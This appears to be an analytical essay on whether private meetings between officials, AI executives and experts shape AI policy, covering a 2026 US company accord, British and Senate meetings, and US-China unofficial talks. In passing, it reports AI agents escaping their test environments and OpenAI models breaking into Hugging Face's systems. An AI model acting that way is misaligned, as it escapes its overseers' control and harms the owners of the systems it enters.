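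On 4 October Trump named four officials to lead what he called the Super Intelligence Force. They were Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force will coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and will consult consumers, religious organisations, companies and others. The tasks Trump announced did not include checking whether the six companies keep their promises. According to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), the group had no budget and no legal authority.

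This is the main public step the government has taken to follow up the accord. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, but there is no public evidence that those meetings have produced one. Competitors who meet to agree on safety also take a legal risk. Chatbot subscribers had sued several of them on 18 September over an alleged agreement to slow down. Even if the companies do everything in the accord, it will be hard to tell whether it has changed their behaviour, because a company that hires an outside evaluator in 2027 may only be continuing what it did in 2025.

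Stan reported that Ferguson had opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, over AI agents that escaped their test environments. Unlike the accord, the FTC can compel a company to hand over documents, and in principle it could sue one for breaking a public promise, because US law forbids businesses to deceive consumers. But it would have to show that the company had misled its customers about something that mattered to them, which would be difficult with a phrase as loose as "robust internal controls".

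On the day of the lunch, Trump also signed an executive order that did bind federal agencies, requiring them to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

### Did the accord displace a regulator?

The accord could have affected policy more by preventing a national AI regulator, which the White House had been considering during the summer, than through its own terms. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed the regulator in a July essay. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency. Brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, preferred a voluntary association like the one that rates films.

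| Proposal | Who would assess AI models | Government's part |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's regulator | An independent body, before a model's wide release | Supervision of the body, on the FINRA pattern |
| Sacks's association | A voluntary industry group | No direct enforcement |
| The September accord | The company's own staff, an outside auditor and a committee of the board | No enforcement; possible laws later |

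In the week of 17 August, Trump phoned Zuckerberg, who objected to the planned AI regulator. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) relayed this from Business Insider, whose source was a senior White House official. Zuckerberg argued that the regulator's appointees should share Trump's preference for light oversight, but he did not ask Trump to abandon the plan. It had not been dropped by 4 September. Three weeks later, Zuckerberg was drafting an accord much closer to what Sacks wanted.

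White House officials had discussed the regulator with Trump and with the leading AI companies, so it was a serious proposal. But there is no evidence that they dropped it because of the accord. The August call shows that Zuckerberg had a motive, but wanting to reassure the public would also have been reason enough to draft the accord.

Trump's own views also count against the claim. On the morning of the lunch, before anyone announced the accord, he said that he would not stifle AI's growth or support calls for "guardrails". With those views, he did not need an accord as an excuse to reject a regulator. But he had let his officials work on the plan for weeks, so he may not have made up his mind. The accord gave him an answer to voters who wanted the government to do something, and it is plausible at best that this made it easier to reject the regulator.

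The text leaves room for stricter rules, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) found that the people involved understood the accord differently. Amodei called it only "a start", and Zuckerberg also called it a start, while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. If Congress later turns the four steps into law, historians may reasonably decide that the accord led to regulation rather than replacing it.

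There is better evidence that a private conversation delayed an AI policy in May 2026. Trump had planned to sign an executive order on AI, but Sacks reportedly persuaded him to cancel in a phone call on the morning of the ceremony. Trump signed an order on 2 June without a public ceremony. It set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models before their release, according to PPC Land, and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it (Fortune, 2026). The call therefore delayed an order by a month at most. It may also have weakened the order's contents, which a researcher could check by comparing the May draft with the June text.

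### Amodei's dinner with the president

Amodei had a better opportunity to persuade Trump than Zuckerberg had at the state dinner. He and Trump dined privately on the evening of 27 September, two days before the lunch. *White House to convene Trump, Johnson and AI leaders Tuesday on safety* (2026), from the website ChinaTechNews, reported that Trump had planned the dinner for 10 p.m., after weeks of public disagreement with AI executives about the technology's dangers. CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) noted that Amodei had been calling for safeguards that Trump rejected.

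At the lunch, Trump repeated that the government would not restrict AI and that there would be no "second place" in the race with China. He also praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters the same day that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". The claim that the dinner made Trump favour binding rules fails a hoop test, at least for the following days, because one would expect some sign of such a change at the lunch.

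The dinner could have had a smaller effect. Amodei wanted more outside scrutiny of AI companies, and the accord includes outside auditors and a reference to future laws. But Zuckerberg was already working on the text, and according to published accounts, he, Huang and administration officials shaped it. The dinner may also have made Amodei more willing to sign a document that fell well short of what he wanted. These are only guesses, so the dinner rates level 1.

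Zuckerberg, unlike Amodei, asked the president for something the president already wanted, so we can't conclude that he is simply the better lobbyist. Haas expected experts to have the most influence when officials are unsure, and Trump seemed fairly sure on this question.

### Sunak and the three chiefs, May 2023

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had been less certain about AI. In March 2023 his government published a policy paper that proposed no new AI regulator and no new law for the time being. On 24 May, Sunak met Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI in Downing Street. By November his government had held the first international summit on AI safety and opened an institute to test advanced models. Sunak had begun to change his position before the May meeting, so the meeting did not start the shift.

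| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter asking for a six-month pause |
| 29 March | The government publishes its policy paper |
| 13 April | Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, argues in the *Financial Times* for slowing the race to "God-like AI" |
| 24 April | The government announces a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI models |
| 18 May | Sunak, on his way to a summit in Japan, tells reporters that AI needs guardrails |
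| 24 May | Sunak meets the three chiefs |
| 30 May | All three sign a one-sentence public statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
| 7 June | The government announces that Britain will host a summit |
| 12 June | Sunak says the three companies will give Britain early access to their models |
| 18 June | The government puts Hogarth in charge of the taskforce |
| 1–2 November | Governments meet at Bletchley Park, and Britain launches its AI Safety Institute |

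The meeting had one immediate result, a joint statement in which Downing Street and the chiefs listed risks ranging from disinformation to existential threats. *The Guardian* reported that this was the first time the prime minister's office had acknowledged an existential threat from AI. This is a level 2 outcome with a documented link to the meeting, although the chiefs helped to write the statement and Sunak may have wanted such language anyway.

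The institute grew out of the taskforce, which already had its funding a month before the meeting, so the meeting neither started the work nor paid for it. It could have influenced the institute's purpose. When ministers announced the taskforce in April, they gave as much weight to building and using British AI as to safety. By the summer, the taskforce was concentrating on the dangers of the most advanced models.

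Much of that change came from Sunak's advisers and appointees. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who advised him on AI, helped to set up the taskforce and organise the summit. Hogarth had published his views six weeks before the Downing Street meeting, so the meeting was not their source. Both men worked on the subject for months, whereas the chiefs had one conversation with Sunak.

The public letters are harder to separate from the meeting, because some of the same people were involved. The March letter had already led newspapers to cover the risk of losing control of AI. Hundreds of researchers signed the May statement along with the three chiefs, and Sunak responded by telling the public that the government was looking at the matter very carefully. He announced the summit a week later. The news that spring would have given a politician ample reason to act, even without a private meeting.

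The chiefs could give Sunak access to their models, which neither his advisers nor the signatories of a letter could. They plausibly agreed to this at the meeting or soon afterwards, since Sunak announced it 19 days later. The agreement was voluntary and took time to have much effect. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not let the institute test their models before release. By November the institute and its American counterpart had together tested a new Anthropic model before release. Sunak's government never made such testing compulsory.

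The summit and the institute are level 3 outcomes, plausibly linked to the May meeting. Britain would probably have had a taskforce for AI safety without the meeting. It is less certain that the summit would have happened, because Sunak needed some confidence that the companies would come and cooperate, and a private conversation was a good way to get it.

### Schumer's nine forums

Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader of the US Senate, and three other senators, two of them Republicans, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" to educate their colleagues. More than 150 invited experts took part in all. Senate committees normally learn about a subject through public hearings, where each senator questions witnesses for a few minutes, but Schumer thought this too slow for AI.

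The first forum, on 13 September, drew more than 60 senators. The 22 guests included Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman, Huang and Bill Gates, along with trade union leaders, civil rights advocates and a few researchers. Reporters had to wait outside. Schumer asked the guests whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and said afterwards that they all raised their hands.

This show of hands showed little agreement, because someone who wanted a licensing agency and someone who wanted a research fund could both raise a hand. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to letting company chiefs advise senators in private. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who was writing his own AI bill, refused to attend. Senators at the first forum had to submit their questions in writing, which made it harder to challenge what a guest said.

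In May 2024 Schumer and his three colleagues published a roadmap for AI policy. It called for the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence and encouraged committees to consider bills on subjects such as elections, privacy, workers and the risks of advanced models. It did not include a bill. The roadmap is a level 2 outcome with a documented link, since its sponsors presented it as the product of the forums.

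The roadmap credited its most prominent figure, $32 billion, to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official body that had recommended the amount in 2021. The number was in a published report, so the senators could have found it without holding the forums. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had chaired the commission and also attended the first forum.

Congress did not appropriate the money, and it has not passed a comprehensive law on AI. In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved several AI bills, including one to give the American AI Safety Institute a basis in law, but the full Senate never voted on that bill. Republicans won the Senate that November, so Schumer lost control of the Senate's schedule.

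Congress did pass a narrower law in 2025. The Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and required websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The roadmap had encouraged senators to consider such legislation. However, the act's sponsors were not among the four senators who ran the forums, and teenage victims and their families had campaigned for it. The act is level 4, but its link to the forums is weak, and it would very probably exist without them.

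The forums gave many senators several hours with leading experts, and some surely learned something. But learning about a subject doesn't necessarily make a senator want to put political effort into it. Unlike Zuckerberg three years later, nobody left with a text ready to sign, and a law needs the consent of far more people than a pledge does. Schumer handed the drafting to committees six months before an election.

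### The Hill and Valley Forum and TikTok

The Hill and Valley Forum brings technology investors and executives together with members of Congress. Jacob Helberg, Christian Garrett and Delian Asparouhov founded it. The forum held an early dinner in Washington in March 2023, the night before TikTok's chief executive testified to a House committee. The guests discussed competition with China, and Helberg was campaigning against TikTok because its parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese. Just over a year later, Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell the app's American business or face a ban. The forum's supporters have given it part of the credit for the law.

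The law is clearly an enforceable change. President Biden signed it in April 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. But enforcement depended on the next president, Trump, who postponed it several times before a new group of investors took over the American business in January 2026.

The forum's part in the law is much less clear. Trump had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, before the forum existed, and courts had blocked him. Members of a House committee on China wrote the 2024 bill with help from the Justice Department, and officials gave legislators classified briefings on the risks. TikTok also hurt its own cause by prompting users to call Congress, which annoyed many of the people who took the calls. The House passed the bill by 352 votes to 65, and a private dinner is unlikely to explain such a wide margin.

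Helberg's lobbying plausibly helped build that majority, because he had access to legislators of both parties and worked on the issue for a long time. The claim that the forum's dinners made a difference is made without evidence. Helberg could have met the same legislators in their offices, and since the forum attracts people who already worry about China, many of them would probably have voted the same way anyway.

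The founders have since gained closer ties to the government. In July 2025 they appeared on stage with Sacks at an event for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Fortune (2025), and Trump had by then nominated Helberg to a senior post at the State Department. The 28-page plan was already written when they discussed it, so the event did not shape it. Helberg's appointment is more likely to influence policy, but it will be hard to distinguish what he does because of the forum from what he would have done as an official anyway.

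### The G7 lunch and Sanders's briefing

AI company chiefs also attended a lunch at the Group of Seven summit in Évian, France, in June 2026. The lunch was very exclusive, but there is no public evidence that any government changed a rule because of it, so it rates level 1. The group's earlier work on AI was slower. In 2023 its leaders asked officials to negotiate a code of conduct for developers. The negotiations took about five months, and the resulting code was still voluntary.

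Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties, to be held on 16 September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported that three people would speak for an hour: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI who has become one of the field's best-known critics; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated how OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Nobody from a leading AI company was due to speak.

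Sanders thus avoided Warren's complaint about Schumer's first forum, but he gave senators no chance to hear the companies answer the charges. Cotra's contribution was potentially the most useful, because senators could ask her about a particular incident, whereas Hinton and Tegmark had been making their general case in public for years. No law has followed, and there is no public sign that the briefing changed any senator's position, so it rates level 1 on present evidence. Two weeks later, Trump and Johnson had lunch with the companies.

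## Have unofficial US-China talks on AI led to government commitments?

While executives were working on their safety accord after the September 2026 state dinner for Xi Jinping, the American and Chinese governments agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. By then, scientists and former officials from the two countries had been privately discussing the dangers of AI for almost seven years. Members of one group link their talks to a 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the US government had publicly taken that position in 2022, so the talks can at most have helped persuade China. The talks may also have helped bring about the 2026 agreements, but a sudden jump in AI's hacking ability explains them at least as well.

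### The channels

The Washington think tank Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Participants described it at a public Brookings event, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, had worried that each country would build up military AI in response to the other, with almost no communication about their intentions. Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired the Tsinghua centre, and the two teams had held 11 rounds by January 2025. Colin Kahl, Biden's former undersecretary of defense for policy, led the American side.

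The Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, have paid for the meetings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024).

Early on, each team wrote memos explaining how it thought AI systems could fail. Meserole reasoned that a country tempted to skip safeguards might justify it by claiming that its rival did not understand the dangers. The memos made that excuse harder to believe. The teams also played war games about accidents. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which players could not tell whether the accident was American or Chinese, and at in-person meetings Americans and Chinese played on the same side. In August 2024 the teams published a joint glossary of AI terms. They have promised to support both governments, but the public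 record does not show who briefs whom, or how often.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety involve scientists more than security experts. Four computer scientists founded them in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026) lists five meetings, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. The Safe AI Forum, an independent non-profit since 2025, organises the meetings, and the Berggruen Institute helped host the one in Venice.

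These scientists publish their conclusions and sometimes take them directly to officials. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024 they agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. The next day they presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' own announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in the Berggruen Institute's magazine Noema, compares the dialogues to Pugwash and credits Pugwash with several treaties, but the evidence for Pugwash's influence on those treaties is weaker than the comparison implies.

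Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, met Xi in Beijing in July 2023 as a private citizen, and the State Department expected him to brief officials afterwards. The official Chinese account of the meeting was mainly about general relations between the two countries. That October, in *Foreign Affairs*, Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison urged Biden and Xi to discuss limits on AI when they next met. The presidents met in California a month later and agreed to hold official talks on AI.

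This sequence makes it plausible that Kissinger helped put AI on the leaders' agenda, a level 2 outcome. But the White House had its own reasons to raise the subject. Before the California meeting, the China specialist Bonnie Glaser said the White House wanted to discuss limiting AI's role in nuclear command, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023).

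### Who thought of human control over nuclear weapons?

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later called this the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on the security risks of AI. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) conceded that the statement "may sound like diplomatic low-hanging fruit".

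Two months after Lima, Kahl told the Brookings audience that the Track II teams had agreed on the same aim and were proud that the presidents had endorsed it. He did not say that the dialogue had caused the statement. Forrest, who had helped pay for the dialogue, went further, saying the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary", but the dates do not support such a simple explanation.

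| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | The Brookings and Tsinghua teams first meet |
| August 2022 | The United States, Britain and France publicly promise to "maintain human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to hold official talks on AI |
| 2 May 2024 | A State Department official invites China and Russia to make the same promise |
| 14 May 2024 | American and Chinese officials meet in Geneva |
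| August 2024 | The Track II teams publish their glossary |
| September 2024 | China declines to endorse a declaration on military AI, signed by about 60 countries, that calls for human control over nuclear weapons |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi issue their statement |

The American position and much of its wording were public two years before the glossary appeared. Kahl was still at the Pentagon in 2022, when his office oversaw a nuclear policy review that committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop". He may have brought the idea from the government to the dialogue. The claim that the Track II teams supplied the American wording therefore fails a hoop test, unless someone finds an earlier draft from the dialogue in the government's files.

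China's agreement needs more explaining because China had turned down similar language in September, though the declaration covered many other subjects and China may have objected to those. Unofficial talks could have made the idea more acceptable in Beijing. Schneider recalled that even the dialogue's early scenarios dealt with AI and nuclear weapons. A separate closed-door meeting in Thailand in May 2024 may also have covered the subject. One participant, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, told DefenseScoop (2024) that nuclear command was among his reasons for wanting unofficial talks to inform policy.

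Official diplomacy is the simpler explanation. Sullivan held several long private meetings with Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, in 2023 and 2024, and went to Beijing less than three months before Lima. China may also have preferred to make the promise directly to Washington, as an equal, rather than sign a text that other countries had written. In any case, the statement required China to give up little. It was not a formal agreement, as Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out, and neither government had announced a plan to let a machine launch nuclear weapons.

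The official talks in Geneva probably contributed little. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) reported that the talks were not believed to have covered nuclear decisions. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated them mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the American delegation, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted to manage specific risks. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who works on the institution's Track II dialogue, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda.

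His criticism also counts against the dialogue. Its members had spent more than four years learning how the other side understood AI, the sort of preparation he thought the officials lacked. Either the officials had not absorbed what the teams had learned, or that knowledge did not help them agree on an agenda.

The Lima statement is a level 2 outcome. It is plausible, but only weakly so, that unofficial (Track II) talks contributed to China's consent. The claim that the glossary produced the statement rests only on Forrest's word.

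### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

The Geneva talks had no second round, and the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. When President Trump visited Beijing that May, the delegations discussed a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). *China US launch AI dialogue*, from a newsletter on Chinese AI safety, reported that China then announced a new official dialogue but did not say what it would cover. The summit produced no signed agreement on AI. The US trade representative said nobody had raised export controls on chips, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

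Officials held their first AI session in September, as part of the regular trade consultations. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, was to lead the American side, according to *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). During Xi's state visit later that month, the governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were worded almost identically, which suggests a negotiated text, although the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

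Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. The military agreement covers much more than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons,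 but is vaguer, since a human can be "involved" in a decision by approving a list of targets in a few seconds.

The dialogue and the incident channel are level 3 outcomes. The guardrails and the military understanding are level 2 until the governments explain what these measures require. None of the four is a binding rule, and Trump said at the same Shenzhen gathering that he opposed global regulation of AI.

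### The London statement

The most likely unofficial source of the 2026 agreements is the London meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held from 17 to 19 April, four weeks before the Beijing summit. Its participants warned that within a year people with very limited resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that had previously required a state. They asked governments to recognise a common threat from non-state groups, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate the response.

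| What the scientists recommended in April | What the two governments had announced by December |
|---|---|
| Treat the spread of AI hacking and biological skills as a common threat | Talks on keeping powerful models from non-state groups |
| Build national capacity to test models for these skills | An expected exchange of testing methods |
| Share information about AI-enabled cyber threats across borders | A channel for reporting AI incidents |
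| Set thresholds for testing and delayed release in a "legal compact" | No joint requirement |
| Make companies that synthesise DNA screen their orders | No joint requirement |

The governments' agreements resemble the scientists' easier recommendations and omit the ones that would constrain companies. Officials may have read the statement and taken the easy parts, or they may have reached the same agreements without seeing it, since cautious governments usually start by sharing information.

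Both groups were probably reacting to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had restricted in April because of its hacking ability. Lawder reported that the Beijing talks came as Mythos was exposing serious flaws in software. The London participants cited AI systems that could find flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A common cause makes the match much weaker evidence that one group influenced the other. The Tsinghua page carrying the statement is dated 27 May, after the summit, so a researcher would also need to know when officials first saw the text.

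Other unofficial talks covered similar topics. David Edelman of MIT, a participant in the Brookings dialogue, said that Chinese participants had told him they worried about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. On 25 August, Chinese officials and American participants, including people from the Asia Society, met in Beijing for a Track 1.5 dialogue with AI on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). That meeting was too late to have prompted the official dialogue, but it could have affected the September agenda.

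The two governments could have got the general idea from public sources. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a policy paper published more than a year before the Beijing summit, had already recommended putting AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi. The governments would probably have begun talking about AI in 2026 even without the unofficial talks, since Mythos had given both a reason to. The link between the unofficial talks and the 2026 agreements is plausible but weak.

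### Independence, access and delay

Sceptics doubt that Chinese participants can speak freely, since most of them work for state universities and institutes. When a journalist at the Brookings event asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI differed, nobody spoke until Schneider joked about "crickets". She then said that the United States had published its policies and that the teams were still waiting for China to do the same. But the Chinese participants disagreed openly about whether AI would soon match human abilities in general. They seemed much freer to argue about technology than to discuss their own military.

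Like the Soviet scientists at Pugwash, Tsinghua's experts might make up for their lack of freedom with access to their leaders, but little is publicly known about their access to Xi and the military.

American participants, by contrast, can say what they like, but their government need not listen. Kahl served under Biden and Hass under Obama, while Trump's Treasury secretary led the official talks of 2026 as part of trade negotiations. The dialogue's influence in Washington has probably fallen since January 2025. Edelman conceded that Track II could never claim more access than official talks, but he argued that outsiders can spend 100 hours on one subject, which officials cannot, and that a government can disown any idea that outsiders suggest.

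The most serious objection is that talks may take the place of limits. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can test models, define thresholds and follow up. Official discussion of AI lapsed for more than a year after the presidents' statement in Lima, which fits this worry, though the change of administration would also explain the gap.

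Defenders reply that the talks have a more modest purpose. Brookings describes the dialogue it wants between the governments as "not a negotiation at all" but a regular exchange about risks and how to reduce them. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said such talks show Washington where China is advancing and where it is vulnerable. These are good reasons to hold talks, but they do not show that talks produce commitments. There is also little sign that dialogue has made either government drop a limit it wanted. The United States tightened its controls on advanced chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and Trump's dislike of AI rules has nothing to do with Track II.

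Hass says progress in the Brookings dialogue is "very jagged", with several fruitless meetings followed by a sudden advance. He may be right, but his view makes the dialogue's value hard to test, because no run of fruitless meetings would count as failure.

### Drafts and testimony

The most useful records on the 2024 statement would be its successive drafts, with dates and authors, and any notes in which American or Chinese officials reported what Track II participants had told them. A Chinese memorandum that recommended the nuclear language and cited the Tsinghua team would come close to proving that the unofficial talks influenced the statement. Historians are unlikely to see one soon. Under US law, people can begin requesting Biden's presidential records in January 2030, though classified ones may take much longer. Sullivan could answer part of the question earlier by saying who first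 proposed the words to China and why Beijing accepted them.

For 2026, a researcher would want the drafts of the May protocol and the date the Treasury or the Chinese foreign ministry received the London statement. Congress could also ask Bessent under oath where the idea for the incident channel came from. If the Treasury drafted the channel proposal before April, the London scientists could not have been its source.

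## Does keeping the public out make these meetings work better or worse?

Privacy seems to help participants in informal elite meetings agree, but it also excludes people whose knowledge or consent the agreement may later need. Discussing an issue in private and then deciding it in public can avoid much of this problem. Participants in the unofficial US-China talks on AI could hardly have discussed in public how their own countries' weapons might fail, but most organisers of informal elite meetings have had more choice about whether to keep the public out. Disclosure laws in the United States, Britain and the European Union do not cover most of these meetings. Competition law may constrain AI companies more, because subscribers have sued four of them over an alleged agreement to slow down.

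### Philadelphia and the Federal Reserve

Defenders of privacy argue that people speak more frankly in private and can change their minds without losing face, which lets them reach agreements that open debate would block. James Madison made this argument about the 1787 convention in Philadelphia, where he and 54 other delegates drafted the US Constitution under a rule of secrecy. According to the historian Jared Sparks, who visited him in 1830, Madison thought that delegates who had taken positions in public would have felt obliged to defend them, and that the convention would not have adopted any constitution if its debates had been open.

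Some of the best evidence on frankness comes from the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. Most of its members did not know until 1993 that the staff kept transcripts of their meetings. The committee then agreed to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) also found that inexperienced members conformed more, but that they prepared better too. It concluded that the better preparation probably outweighed the loss from conformity.

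Privacy makes people franker, but it also makes it easier for them to turn up unprepared. People were still more guarded and better prepared when publication was delayed by five years, so organisers who promise to release a transcript years later should expect guests to be more careful.

A 1955 experiment by the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard supports the claim about changing one's mind. They asked students to judge the lengths of lines and exposed them to other people's wrong answers. Students who had already written down their judgements were less likely to follow the group. This fits Madison's account, except that the students who changed their minds were wrong to do so. People who have not committed themselves are easier to bring to agreement, whether or not the group is right.

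Studies of real politics also give privacy some support. Jürg Steiner and colleagues, in *Deliberative Politics in Action* (2004), compared parliamentary debates in several countries. Politicians treated opposing arguments with more respect in closed committees but justified their own positions more fully in public sessions. Daniel Naurin, in *Deliberation Behind Closed Doors* (2007), compared companies' public and private letters to officials in Brussels and Stockholm and found no evidence that business lobbyists were more selfish in private. If anything, the private letters appealed more to the public interest.

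But sometimes open debate ought to block an agreement. The delegates in Philadelphia settled part of their dispute over slavery by counting three-fifths of enslaved people when allotting seats in Congress, and by protecting the slave trade until 1808. Enslaved people had no representative at the convention. The delegates then sent their text to state conventions, which debated it in public, and complaints there led to the Bill of Rights. This history supports drafting in private, but not giving the drafters the final decision.

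### Jasanoff's case against self-regulation

Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and politics, has criticised scientists' meetings for excluding the people who will live with the results. She, J. Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, that Asilomar was a poor model for governing gene editing. They thought that scientists who regulate themselves start by narrowing the question to the hazards they know best, that others may then comment only on those hazards, and that experts dismiss broader objections as ignorance of the science.

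Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that the 1975 conference had allowed geneticists "to push research to its limits without endangering public health". Jasanoff and colleagues objected that this assumes scientists have a right to push research to its limits unless they can identify a physical danger. People may also care about who will own a technology, who will be able to afford it and whether anyone should use it. For example, in 2011, when Germany's national ethics council considered the genetic testing of embryos, 11 members wanted to ban it entirely. The 13 in the majority wanted to allow it only under strict conditions, and parliament followed them.

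Critics of Asilomar's narrow agenda point mainly to the later fight over genetically modified crops. Participants had left out the release of engineered organisms, and the disputes of the following decades were largely about what such releases would do to farmers, trade and biodiversity. This shows that experts can miss the questions that matter most to other people, but not that a broader conference in 1975 would have prevented the fight. In 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate on the crops, called *GM Nation?*, which included more than 600 meetings and drew about 37,000 completed questionnaires but didn't settle the matter. Most people who returned the questionnaires were hostile to the crops, and the government still approved one type of maize in principle.

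Defenders of self-regulation can reply that scientists are often the first to see a hazard, and that waiting for a representative gathering would mean doing nothing in the meantime. *The role of scientific self-regulation for the control of genome editing* (2017), an article in *EMBO Reports*, argued that Asilomar and the 2015 Napa meeting show how self-regulation and public deliberation can together lead to regulation. Jasanoff and her co-authors partly agree. They called it "wholly laudable" that leading scientists should urge responsible research, and differ from the defenders mainly over who should set the agenda once scientists have warned of a hazard.

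Critics also argue that private agreements lack support when someone challenges them, as happened to the NETmundial Initiative. By contrast, when Cambridge, Massachusetts, had residents review the gene-splicing rules, the city kept the rules and added more.

Jenny de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin and colleagues tested the point about support with experiments in *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014). They gave people different descriptions of how representatives had made a decision about schools. Openness increased acceptance of the decision, but a careful explanation after a closed meeting usually worked as well as opening the meeting. An open meeting did better only when the discussion came close to an ideal of reasoned debate. People may be less forgiving when a private group decides about a technology that could kill them than when the subject is schools. Still, the result suggests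 that organisers can regain some of the support they lose by meeting in private if they publish their reasons.

### Guest lists and citizens' assemblies

Publishing the guest list is the remedy with the fewest drawbacks. It should reduce frankness only slightly, since it doesn't reveal who said what, although organisers who apply the Chatham House Rule would have to make an exception to it. Lists can show who gets access, but not whether those people get what they want. When the European Commission began publishing lists of its leaders' meetings, the campaign group Transparency International counted more than 4,300 between December 2014 and June 2015, over 75 per cent of them with corporate lobbyists.

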